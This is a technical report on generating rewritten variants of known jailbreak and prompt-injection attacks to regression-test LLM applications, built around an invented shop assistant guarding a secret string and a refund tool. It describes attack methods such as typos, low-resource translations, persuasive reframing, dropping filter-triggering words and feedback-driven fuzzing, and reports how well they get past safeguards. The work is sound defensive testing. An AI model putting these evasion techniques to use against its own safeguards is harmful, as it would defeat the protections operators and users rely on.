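# Automated generation of adversarial test variants for regression testing of LLM applications

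## What is being tested, and why one wording of an attack is not enough

Regression testing means rerunning a stored set of tests after each change to a program to catch regressions, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it. Teams that build products on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can test security the same way. They keep a collection of known attacks, which are texts that once made their product or a similar one do something its makers forbid, and resend them whenever the model, the instructions or a filter changes.

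Automated generation of adversarial variants enlarges that collection by rewriting each known attack in many forms, such as a translation or the same demand inside a different story. The known attack, stored with its goal, is the seed. A rewritten form meant to keep that goal is a variant, and the program or model that produces it is the generator. Rewriting sometimes destroys the attack. For example, a paraphrase can turn a demand for a secret into a polite question about secrets in general. A variant is therefore valid only if it still has the seed's goal.

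### The application and the changes that call for a retest

An LLM application is a product built on a language model, which is only one of its parts. The running example in this report is an invented online shop with a customer-service assistant. The shop's developers have written instructions that the model receives before every conversation. These cover how to greet people and when to refund a purchase, and they include a meaningless secret string that the assistant must never reveal. The developers included the string because a leak would be easy to detect and harm nobody. When a customer asks a question, the application finds matching passages in help pages and product reviews and adds them to the model's input. The model can also call a tool, a function outside the model that carries out an action. This tool issues refunds, and during tests it writes to a dummy ledger. A filter checks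 each chat message before it reaches the model. The team has 40 seed attacks, and its generator makes 10 variants of each, for a total of 400 variants.

A change to any of these parts can alter how the assistant responds to an attack. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of an LLM system that can change: the underlying model, the prompts (the texts that tell it what to do), the settings for generating output, the ordinary program code around the model, and the tools and filters. A new document collection also counts as a change, because its passages end up in the same input as the instructions. Even changes that look small should be tested. For example, an employee who adds one sentence asking the assistant to be as accommodating as possible has edited the same text that holds the rule about the secret string.

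The team has least control over the model. The provider chooses when to retire it, and after that date requests to it fail. OpenAI, for example, has scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for changes that moved applications away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and estimated that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes on the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite. That figure probably understates the testing, because a team can test without writing it down, and 11% of the changes did add a line of checking code. Still, most of these teams seem to have switched models before checking whether their applications still worked.

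Other changes come without notice. Providers can replace a hosted model without changing its address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out, and they rarely disclose what got worse. To estimate how often this happens, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tracked 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities returned for the first piece of output. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, and 34 of the 37 concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider the researchers asked would give details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin,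 Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. One of these has a public explanation. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A shop that retests only after its own edits would miss such a swap, so it also needs to rerun the attacks on a schedule.

### What model updates do to working applications

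Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) gave an early statement of the problem in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They had five OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation label online texts as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts, and treated every pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. The effect of an update depended on the prompt: between one snapshot of gpt-3.5-turbo and the next, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 public comments dropped from 76.7% to 67.1% with the plainest prompt, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with a prompt that included two worked examples. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy improved, the new model still mislabelled at least one text that the old model had labelled correctly.

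Conventional regression testing doesn't work well for this. In ordinary software, one failing test points to a fault, but a model update routinely changes individual answers (in this study, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong). A team that treated every such change as a fault would never finish, and the overall average doesn't show where the losses are. Ma and colleagues therefore propose judging results by slice, a group of related test cases reported together. They also want tests to record the prompt version along with the model version, and to allow for output that varies from run to run. The numbers come from one classification task and outdated models, but the diagnosis has held up better.

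*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when newer models were used in Tursio, the enterprise search application made by their own company, which turns plain-language questions into database queries. Its prompts passed 100% of the regression tests on GPT-4-32k, but the same prompts passed only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models invented column names and left out sorting that the question only implied, and GPT-4.5-preview also returned output that the surrounding program could not read. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the developers had tuned the prompts until every test passed on the old model, so no newer model could score higher. New prompts with explicit formatting rules brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. Because this repair replaces the instructions, a security team needs to rerun its attacks once the functional tests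 pass again.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on writing Python code, generating each solution ten times. The tasks came from benchmarks rather than a deployed application. From GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, the share of solutions with missing imports or declarations rose by 10.7 percentage points on one benchmark and by 51.6 on the other. On the first benchmark, the share of incorrect programs fell by about 4 points, so a team that tracked only correctness there would have recorded an improvement and missed the rise in missing imports or declarations.

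The problem persists in newer models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 public benchmark questions 50 times on each of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. In the six of nine comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still made mistakes, so the shares may well be lower for an easier workload.

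*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign, such as the new model's confidence in its answer, that would let a team test only the cases likely to break. No single sign worked on all six benchmarks. Going back to the old model is not automatically safe either, and needs its own retest. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), where models judged whether documents matched search queries, upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements under one prompt, while returning to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's.

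These studies show that an application's behaviour shifts when the model beneath it changes. Some results improve while others get worse, partly depending on the prompt. All of the studies measured ordinary tasks, so they do not show how large the shift is for attacks, but model updates probably also affect whether an application refuses an attack.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and one complete test case

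A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give output that its rules forbid. For example, a customer might talk a shop's assistant into insulting other customers. Prompt injection is text, often hidden in a document or web page, that an attacker uses to try to replace the application's instructions with their own. For example, an attacker might post a product review containing an instruction to issue a refund. When an innocent customer later asks about the product, the application retrieves the review, which the filter on chat messages has not examined, and the model treats the instruction as a command.

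The two overlap. A customer can type a message into the chat window that claims to replace the instructions, and people use both names for that. The team doesn't need to choose between the names as long as the test file records where the text enters. Of the team's 40 seeds, 24 enter through the chat and 16 through a retrieved document.

Here is one of the chat seeds written out in full, with the attack described and not quoted:

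| Part of the test case | Content |
|---|---|
| Seed | A chat message that poses as an internal audit and asks the assistant to repeat its instructions |
| Goal | Make the assistant reveal the secret string |
| Place where the text enters | The customer's chat message, at the start of a new conversation |
| Forbidden outcome | The secret string reaches the customer, whole or in a form that anyone can easily turn back into it |
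| Judge | A program that removes spaces, punctuation and capitals from the reply and searches it for the string, also spelled backwards and in common encodings |
| Harmless counterpart | A chat message that asks the assistant to repeat the shop's refund policy word for word; the reply must state the 30-day limit |

The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve, and the generator has to preserve it when rewriting the seed. The forbidden outcome, which is easy to confuse with the goal, is an event that a test can observe. If a seed targets the refund tool, the forbidden outcome is an entry in the dummy ledger, so an assistant that calls the tool fails even if it politely declines in the chat.

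The judge is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. Even a string search, one of the simplest judges, makes mistakes. For example, it misses a leak when the assistant gives the string away as a riddle. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successful. If the team runs all 400 variants once and the judge counts 12 successes, the rate is 3%.

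The harmless counterpart is needed because an assistant that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. It deliberately resembles the seed by also asking for a text to be repeated. A filter that blocks every message with the word "repeat" therefore stops the attack but fails the counterpart, and the team learns that its new protection also blocks harmless requests.

### Two relations between inputs and outputs

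Writing out the correct reply to each of 400 variants would be tedious. Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, avoids this by checking whether the outputs for related inputs are themselves related as expected. For example, a tester who does not know the square of a large number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) applies the method to language models and recommends rerunning such tests whenever the model, the prompt or the context of use changes.

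Formally, write f(x) for the output of the application on input x. Let x₁ be the source input and x₂ the follow-up input that a program derives from it. A metamorphic relation consists of an input relation R_i and an output relation R_o, with the requirement

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs satisfy R_i, the outputs must satisfy R_o. A test fails when the first relation holds and the second does not.

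For a harmless question, R_i holds when x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, and R_o holds when the two answers are equivalent. For example, "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and "What's the return window for a kettle?" should both produce the answer 30 days. An ordinary paraphrase test like this one checks for inconsistent answers and involves no attempt to trick the assistant.

Attack variants need a different pair of relations. R_i requires that x₂ pursue the same goal as x₁, which is the condition for a valid variant. This is looser than requiring a paraphrase, because a demand that has been translated and placed in a fictional dialogue can have the same goal as a blunt one without paraphrasing it. R_o requires that the forbidden outcome not occur. The wording of the refusal does not matter, so an assistant that apologises in response to the seed and changes the subject in response to the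 variant can pass both times.

Reusing the equivalence relation for attacks would give both false failures and false passes. Two refusals might count as a failure because their wording differs. Worse, if the assistant leaked the string in response to both the seed and the variant, the test would pass because the outputs agree.

The output relation for attacks is hardly a relation, because it applies the same absolute ban to every output without comparing outputs. The metamorphic part is on the input side. Because a variant shares the seed's goal, it can reuse the seed's forbidden outcome and judge, so one carefully written test case covers ten new texts without further labelling. This reuse is only as reliable as R_i. If the generator loses the goal, the assistant's harmless reply to a harmless text is wrongly counted as a successful defence.

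Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using ordinary language tasks and 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests showed a violation. The group checked 937 violations by hand and found that around 62% were genuine. The rest were false alarms, for example because the transformation had changed the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate is closer to 11%, which is still high for changes that in many cases should have made no difference.

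### Why replaying one string is weak evidence

Suppose the audit seed once succeeded against the shop's assistant. The team adds a filter that blocks any message containing a distinctive phrase from the seed. When they replay the seed, the test passes, but this only confirms that the filter recognises that phrase. The model and its instructions have not changed, and any message that makes the same demand without the phrase still reaches the model.

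A pass can be just as narrow when no filter is involved, because models react to wording in ways that are hard to predict from its meaning. Ma and colleagues compared placing the same short instruction before the text with placing it after. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, moving the instruction to the end raised accuracy on GitHub discussions from 63.8% to 79.3%, but lowered it on the public comments from 68.8% to 51.8%. The task was sorting comments rather than resisting attacks, but if the position of a sentence can matter that much, refusing one wording of an attack is weak evidence that the model will refuse similar wordings. Attackers exploit this by rephrasing after a refusal. When they base their revisions on how the defended system behaves, the attack is called adaptive.

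The assistant may also respond differently when the identical message is sent twice, refusing once and complying once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues, separates two causes. First, the software deliberately picks each next piece of text at random, in proportion to probabilities that the model computes, and a setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. Second, the probabilities themselves shift slightly depending on the hardware that handles the request and the other requests that the server is processing at the same moment. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the first cause, and the GPT-5 models in Xu and Wu's study do not accept a temperature setting.

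A single run can miss an attack that works only some of the time. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the application passes all n runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a seed attack works one time in ten, the application passes a single replay with probability 0.9. The team needs 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing that attack succeed at least once.

Xu and Wu checked how many regressions a single run per model would have revealed. Across their nine comparisons, they found 202 cases in which the answers to a question had become reliably worse. In a single randomly chosen run of each version, 87 of these cases changed from right to wrong, 105 showed no change, and 10 appeared to improve. A team that ran each question only once per version would have missed more than half of the real losses.

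Repeating an attack and rewording it fix different weaknesses in a test, so neither can replace the other. Replaying the audit seed 29 times gives a fair estimate of how often that message works, but a filter that matches its wording would block every replay. Running ten variants once each may find the gap in the filter, but one run each is too few to estimate how often any of them works.

The 40 seeds alone form a fixed suite, a set of test inputs whose wording does not change between runs. The team can add frozen variants, which it generates once, stores, and reruns unchanged on later versions of the assistant, or it can have the generator produce fresh variants for each test run. Frozen variants give both versions of the assistant the same inputs, but over the months they become known strings too, and someone can write a filter for them. Fresh variants avoid that problem, but if the attack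 success rate rises from 3% to 5%, the new version may be weaker or the new variants may be more effective.

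## Rewriting a known attack without feedback from the application

The simplest generators produce all their variants before any are run against the application. They change a seed attack in a prescribed way and store the result. Because they don't use the application's responses, their variants aren't skewed towards attacks that happen to work on one version of it. But they also can't drop an approach that keeps failing, so many of the variants may reveal no weaknesses.

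### The main ways to rewrite an attack

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Weakness it can expose | Cost to produce | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character edits | Spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals | Words and their order | Filters that match exact text | A few lines of code | Heavy typos make the demand unreadable |
| Adding or deleting a word | One adjective or adverb | The rest of the sentence | Reliance on a familiar phrase | A grammar program | The deleted word carried the goal |
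| Synonym replacement | Single words | Sentence structure | Keyword lists | A dictionary or word database | The new word means something else in context |
| Translation | The language | The demand | Filters or safety training that work mainly in English | One translation, sometimes another for the reply | The assistant doesn't understand the text |
| Back-translation (into another language and back) | Some wording | Language and demand | Filters that match phrases | Two translations | The text comes back almost unchanged |
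| Paraphrase by a language model | Wording and sentence structure | The goal | Refusals that depend on wording | One model call for several versions | The demand becomes a harmless question |
| Change of speaker or tone | Who claims to be writing, and how | The demand | Rules that give way to claimed authority or a different style | One model call | The new speaker asks for something else |
| Persuasive reframing | The reasons given | The demand | Willingness to make exceptions | One model call | The reasons bury the demand |
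| Encoding | The symbols that represent the text | The decoded text | Filters that can't read what the model can | A few lines of code | The model can't decode the text either |
| Change of position or file format | Where the text stands, or the file that holds it | The wording | Input that no filter examines | New test documents | The text never reaches the model |

Producing variants usually takes less work than testing them. If the shop's generator returns ten versions per call, covering the 40 seeds takes 40 calls, but testing the variants takes 400 runs of the assistant and 400 judgements.

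Character edits are the easiest to automate. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool that Terragni's group used for the 560,000 metamorphic tests. The tool uses ordinary code for simple edits and a language model for paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown" to a question about glaciers that the supplied text could not settle, but gave a wrong answer after the tool added random spaces. A single pair of runs can't rule out chance, and edits of this kind often have no effect. In *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), edits from the CheckList library succeeded in only 12% of cases against programs that use language models to classify text. In the shop, however, one typo in the right place gets the audit seed past the phrase filter.

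Synonym replacement needs care because it can change an attack's meaning. The program in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and leaves names, numbers and negations alone. It looks up related words, discards those that belong to a different part of speech, and adjusts the replacement's ending to fit the sentence. Even so, if "directions" replaces "instructions", the audit seed may become a question about how to get to the shop. Deleting "internal" from "internal instructions" carries a similar risk, because "instructions" alone could mean the instructions for returning a kettle.

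Translating an unsafe request can make a model much more likely to comply, depending on the language. SORRY-Bench, by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), consists of 440 potentially unsafe requests and 20 rewrites of each, including five translations. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that a Qwen model complied with 34.7% of the requests in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam, compared with 15.6% in French and 16.9% in simplified Chinese, which are close to the rate for the original wording. When an attack in Tamil fails, the assistant may have refused it or not understood it. The shop's team can check by also translating the harmless counterpart. If the assistant correctly states the 30-day limit, it probably understands Tamil well enough for the failed attack to count as a refusal. The string search should also work on a Tamil reply, unless the assistant spells the secret string in Tamil letters.

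SORRY-Bench also includes six writing styles, such as slang and questions, and five persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to logic. The Qwen model complied with slang requests more often than with the originals (21.8% of the time) and with role-play requests less often (16.1%). Role play is a well-known jailbreak technique, so a method's reputation doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. For the audit seed, one rewrite could have a new colleague make the auditor's demand, while a persuasive version would keep the auditor and add that the shop might fail an inspection. The new colleague might only ask how refunds work, which the assistant is allowed to explain to anyone.

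None of the 20 rewrites changes the text's position or the file type, and both are worth testing in an application that reads documents. The shop's team can move a planted instruction from the end of a product review to the middle, or put the same words in a PDF instead of a web page. If the attack then succeeds for the first time, the cause is probably how the application collects and arranges its input. If the PDF version fails, the program that extracts the text may have dropped the passage, so the team should log the model's complete input and check that the planted text is there.

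Methods can also be combined. Moshood and colleagues' program picks a text from a pool, applies one of seven edits and, if the result passes some automatic checks, returns it to the pool for further editing. The number of variants grows quickly. Applying two different methods from the table's ten in sequence gives 90 ordered pairs, or 3,600 variants for the shop's 40 seeds. Small shifts in meaning also add up, and testers can no longer tell from a success which change caused it. It therefore makes sense to combine mainly methods that change different things, such as the language and position of the text, and to store every step.

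### Paraphrase by a language model, step by step

The procedure starts with the goal, which the test file for the audit seed already states. A generator that receives only the message may mistake the message's topic for the goal.

The team then lists what every version must preserve. Each version of the audit seed must enter through the chat and ask for something the assistant cannot supply without revealing the string. A refund seed would also have to keep its order number and amount. The list for paraphrasing prompts in *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for language models that carry out security tests, is longer and includes the objective, input data, numerical definitions, constraints, success conditions and output format.

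Next, the team asks for several versions in one call, so that the generator can make them differ from one another. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for five versions of each attack that kept the intent but varied the synonyms, sentence order and framing. The seed is itself an instruction to a language model, so the request also needs to tell the generator not to obey it, and should mark clearly where the seed begins and ends. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar rule for exam questions, instructing the model to rephrase each one without answering it, but the rule matters more with attacks.

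The request should also forbid the seed's telltale words, as Maiorano's did, or the shop's filter may block all ten variants because of the same phrase. Maiorano's word-matching filter blocked a smaller share of the paraphrases than of the originals. For the audit seed, the forbidden words might be "audit", "repeat" and "instructions". Models don't always obey such a ban, so a program should search the output for these words. A generator that is forbidden to write "instructions" might also drop the demand for them, so the team should state the attack's goal separately from the seed's wording.

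Removing near-duplicates comes next. Moshood and colleagues used the Jaccard distance between two texts. If A and B are the sets of words in the texts, the distance is

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is 0 when the texts use the same words and 1 when they have none in common. "How long do I have to return a kettle?" and "How long have I got to return a kettle?" share 8 of 10 different words, so their distance is 0.2. "What's the return window for a kettle?" shares only 3 of 13 with the first question, a distance of 0.77. Moshood and colleagues kept a variant only if it was at least 0.4 away from its seed and from every variant of that seed already kept. This left 1,849 texts from 87 of their 97 seeds. A threshold of 0.2 would have kept 11,081 texts and all 97 seeds, while 0.6 would have kept 205 texts and lost about half the seeds. A strict threshold can thus remove all the variants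 of some seeds, and the shop's team should check that each of its 40 still has some.

Finally, the team stores the variants together with everything needed to explain where they came from. Here is the record for one variant of the audit seed, again with the text described and not quoted:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant reveal the secret string |
| Must preserve | A demand that the assistant can meet only by revealing the string; entry through the chat |
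| Forbidden words | "audit", "repeat", "instructions" |
| Variant | A supposed new colleague wants to see everything the developers wrote for the assistant |
| Distance from the seed | 0.81 |
| Generator | Exact model version, temperature, the number that initialises random choices, full text of the request |
| Status | Frozen, with the date of generation |

By default, LLMORPH uses the model under test to rewrite the inputs, so a team that upgrades its application's model also changes its generator and any new variants. A fixed generator avoids this, but the whole suite then reflects one model's tendencies. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairs that alter a model's internal activity, addressed this dependence on one model by generating its variants with Mistral Large and then again with GPT-4o, and the results remained stable.

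*PatchBench* also shows how to divide a fixed number of variants between methods. It turns each known jailbreak into 19 harmful variants: 10 paraphrases, 2 translations, 3 with changed punctuation, 3 with changed spelling or grammar, and 1 with changed capitalization. It also adds 10 harmless texts to detect excessive refusals, 5 of which copy the structure of the original attack. The shop's team could divide its ten variants per seed into four paraphrases, two translations, and one each with typos, a different speaker, added persuasion and a new position. Setting these numbers in advance keeps the generator from filling the suite with the variants that are easiest to produce.

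### Controlled paraphrase: AUGMENT

The procedure above produces free paraphrases, in which the generator may change anything except the goal. Free paraphrases vary widely, but when one succeeds, the team can't tell whether a word, the sentence order or the tone made the difference. Controlled paraphrase allows only one named kind of change at a time. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called AUGMENT.

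A tester using AUGMENT first chooses the group whose language the test should represent, then derives explicit rules from linguistic research on how that group writes. The rules guide the generator and later serve as a checklist for its output. Chataigner and colleagues tried one dialect, African American English, and four changes to grammar, vocabulary or style that don't represent a particular group: different prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, and formal style. A paraphrase counts as valid if it follows the rule for its type, keeps the meaning and sounds like something a real person would write.

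GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote 120 short texts from BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, and annotators checked the results. Depending on the kind of change, 64% to 92% of GPT-4o's paraphrases were valid, and 65% to 89% of DeepSeek-V3's. Both models did best with formal style. GPT-4o did worst with dialect, leaving one text in ten unchanged. DeepSeek-V3 did worst with prepositions, mostly because it made changes other than the permitted one.

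Synonym substitution changed the meaning most often. Annotators rejected about 7% of GPT-4o's synonym versions and 13% of DeepSeek's for altered meaning, compared with less than 4% for every other kind of change. Each figure is the share of paraphrases that were invalid multiplied by the share of those that annotators rejected for altered meaning.

A security team can't adopt these validity rates unchanged, because an attack doesn't have to sound natural. A paraphrase that fails AUGMENT's test of realism may still be a valid variant. Realism matters more for the harmless counterparts, which stand in for real customers. If the shop's filter blocks a question about refunds in African American English but allows it in standard English, controlled paraphrase will reveal a fault that harms customers without stopping any attacker.

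Chataigner and colleagues filtered the paraphrases automatically, picked one of the remaining paraphrases for each text at random and used them to rebuild the full BBQ test of 58,492 questions. They ran it on nine open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, MPT, Falcon and Gemma 3 families. Accuracy fell or became more variable for almost all of them, especially Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Gemma 3 12B was the most accurate, but its stereotype bias score also changed the most, by up to 8 percentage points with synonyms. For three other models, switching between active and passive voice had the largest effect, at up to 2 points. The models may be more sensitive than these results show, because the test kept the original text wherever no paraphrase passed the filter.

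The models are small and the task involves no attacks. Still, if the most disruptive kind of change differs from model to model, replacing the model may change which rewriting method the application handles worst. The shop's team should therefore compare the old and new versions separately for each method.

### What blind rewriting found in 2023 and in 2026

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether paraphrasing could revive jailbreaks that had stopped working. The study combined jailbreak prompts that people had shared online with questions from 13 forbidden areas. Between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the average success rate of prompts from the major jailbreak communities dropped from 0.671 to 0.103. When one of the failed prompts accompanied a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the November version refused that too. Shen and colleagues suspected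 that OpenAI had added a safeguard against jailbreak prompts. If so, it probably detected the prompts themselves, much as the shop's filter detects a phrase from the audit seed.

They then rewrote the prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase them with two different requests, and by adding random typos. All the figures below are for the November version of GPT-3.5:

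| Rewrite | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| Back-translation | 0.344 | 0.600 |
| Model paraphrase, first request | 0.376 | 0.687 |
| Model paraphrase, second request | 0.359 | 0.714 |
| Typos in 1% of words | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| Typos in 5% of words | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| Typos in 10% of words | 0.279 | 0.857 |

The rise from 0.477 to 0.857 concerns only the best prompt under each condition. On average, typos in 10% of the words worked less well than typos in 5%, perhaps because heavy damage helps some prompts and ruins others. Without any jailbreak, the forbidden questions had a success rate of 0.416 on the November model, partly because they include requests for legal and financial advice that it often answered. Every kind of rewritten jailbreak had a lower average success rate than this. Rewriting evidently got many prompts past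 the safeguard, but the averages don't show that the jailbreaks raised the success rate once past it.

Shen and colleagues needed, on average, between seven and ten paraphrases to beat a prompt's original success rate. If the reported success rates come from the attempts that finally worked, they overstate what a single blind rewrite achieves.

More recently, Moshood and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, of which the models refused 94 and 93 respectively. The researchers then sent each model 1,836 variants of the requests. Automatic judges reported 312 cases in which a model refused the original but complied with a variant. The researchers read these cases and confirmed that in only 19 had the model really complied and the variant kept its harmful intent. That is about 0.6% of the 3,417 tests that used variants of requests the model had originally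 refused.

Paraphrase accounted for 8 successes in 1,143 tests, and synonym replacement for 4 in 965. Adding a word produced 3 in 446, and deleting one produced 1 in 226. The remaining 3, in 591 tests, came from replacing the group of people that a request targeted, which arguably makes a new request rather than a variant. Switching between first and third person produced none, in only 46 tests. The researchers consider the numbers too small to rank the methods. Each success counts towards the last edit, even if several came before it. The researchers checked only the cases that the automatic judges had flagged, so they may have missed some successes.

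The difference between the two studies' results doesn't show how much safety improved in three years. Shen and colleagues rewrote elaborate jailbreaks that a safeguard had apparently learned to recognise, while Moshood and colleagues rewrote plain requests with no jailbreak. The newer study also used a small, older paraphrasing model, and a stronger one might have produced more successful rewrites. Neither study tested a complete application with its own instructions and tools.

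At the 2026 rate, about two of the shop's 400 variants would be real successes. The number could well be higher, because the shop's seeds are attacks that once worked. To find such rare successes, the team needs either many more variants or a generator that learns from the assistant's responses.

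## Searching for variants with feedback from the application

A generator that learns from the application's responses works in a loop. It selects an attack, changes it, runs the application on the result, scores the response and decides whether to keep the new variant. It repeats these steps until it succeeds or reaches its limit on runs.

For example, the shop's assistant now refuses the audit seed. Suppose a variant in which the sender claims to be a new colleague makes the assistant leak the string in one of five runs, while a more formal version of the auditor's message does not in any of five runs. The program keeps the colleague's message and rewrites it next, whereas a generator without feedback would treat the two variants alike.

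The loop only helps if scores differ, because the program can't choose between variants that all fail every time. Testers can get finer scores by running each variant several times, or by having a model grade how close a response came to the goal, for example from 0 to 10. The shop's string search only distinguishes success from failure, so testers need repeated runs to see which variants succeed more often.

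The main designs differ in what they rewrite and what they keep:

| Design | What the generator rewrites | What survives | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored history | The seed, in view of the best earlier variants and their scores | The top scorers | Several runs per variant, hundreds per seed | Rewordings of early successes |
| Fuzzing with a seed pool | One text from the pool | Every success | Tens to hundreds of runs per goal | Descendants of a few productive seeds |
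| Tree search with pruning | Each survivor of the last round | The top scorers of the new round | Tens of runs per goal | Attacks that show gradual progress |
| Diversity archive | A random stored variant, moved to another cell of a grid | The better of two variants in each cell | Tens of thousands of runs | Kinds of attack that the grid names |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing; it writes new attacks from the goal | Changes to the generator itself | A training run, then little per variant | Responses that the reward model mistakes for successes |

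### A history of scored prompts: Maatphor

Salem, Paverd and Köpf (2023) introduced Maatphor, which they believed to be the first tool for automatic variant analysis of prompt injections. It is designed for defenders who have just learned of a new injection. Defenders usually respond by adding an instruction or a classifier tailored to that injection's text. Maatphor uses the injection as a seed and searches for variants that get past the repaired system.

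Maatphor starts with a goal, which an analyst writes or the tool extracts from the seed. It gives a generator, GPT-3.5 Turbo, this goal along with the best variants so far and their scores. It also gives the generator seven rules, which include preserving the goal, learning from high-scoring variants and not repeating earlier texts. Maatphor then plants each new variant in a web page and has the application process the page, normally testing each variant five times. It records the share of successful trials as the variant's score and adds it to the history.

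The application under test was an agent, a program in which a model decides which tools to call. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and could read and write files. Salem and colleagues gave it three injected tasks from earlier research. In the misinformation task, the agent had to deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel prize, although this contradicted the page. In the fraud task, it had to include a link to a fake voucher in its output. In the third task, it had to summarise a fictional text about a pharaoh in the style of a pirate. All the seeds failed in every trial.

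For the fraud task, a string search looked for words from the link and the offer. For the misinformation task, it counted the attack as failed if the answer contained a phrase confirming the prize. A model can confirm a fact in many ways, so Salem and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour judge. They collected 20 normal answers, and 20 more by asking the model directly to hide the prize. About a quarter of the second group mentioned the prize anyway. After removing these, they kept 15 answers of each kind. An embedding model turned every answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar answers lay close together. The judge found the five reference answers closest to a new one and scored it by the fraction that came from the group that hid the prize. The pirate task used the same method with 19 answers of each kind.

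Salem and colleagues also read the outputs of the two best variants for each task and judge:

| Task and judge | Seed | Best variant: automatic score / by hand | Second best: automatic score / by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, string search | 0% | 60% / 60% | 40% / 40% |
| Misinformation, nearest neighbours | 0% | 72% / 80% | 64% / 80% |
| Fraud, string search | 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
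| Pirate style, nearest neighbours | 0% | 68% / 80% | 64% / 80% |

In each case, Maatphor produced a variant that scored at least 60% within 40 iterations. In a side experiment closer to the example of the shop's secret string, injected text made an agent fetch a random number from a file in another folder in nearly half the attempts.

The fraud task nearly failed because of how the goal was worded. With the automatically extracted goal, no variant scored above 20%. A handwritten goal about convincing the user to click did no better, but another about embedding the link in the output produced perfect scores within the first few attempts. Salem and colleagues suspect that the generator is sensitive to small changes of wording and resists openly malicious goals. The successful wording was also closer to what the string search measured. If a search finds no successful variant against the shop's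 assistant, the team should reword the goal and search again before trusting the result.

Salem and colleagues measured the value of feedback by running Maatphor three times per task with the history of scores and three times without it. For all three tasks, feedback produced more effective variants. They show the comparison only in charts and report no counts or statistical test, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. They also found that several parallel searches beat a single one if each had enough iterations.

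These success rates come from a 2023 agent on a model that OpenAI is about to shut down, so they are weak evidence of what a search would find in a current application. The number of runs a search needs is easier to estimate. At 50 variants per seed and five trials per variant, the shop would need 250 runs for one seed and 10,000 for all 40, compared with 400 for its blind variants.

### Fuzzing with a pool of seeds

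Fuzzing is a testing method from 1990 that feeds a program many altered inputs to try to make it crash. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied it to jailbreaks in *GPTFUZZER*. Their opening example amounts to a small regression test, in which a jailbreak that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 failed on the next until they added text in front of it.

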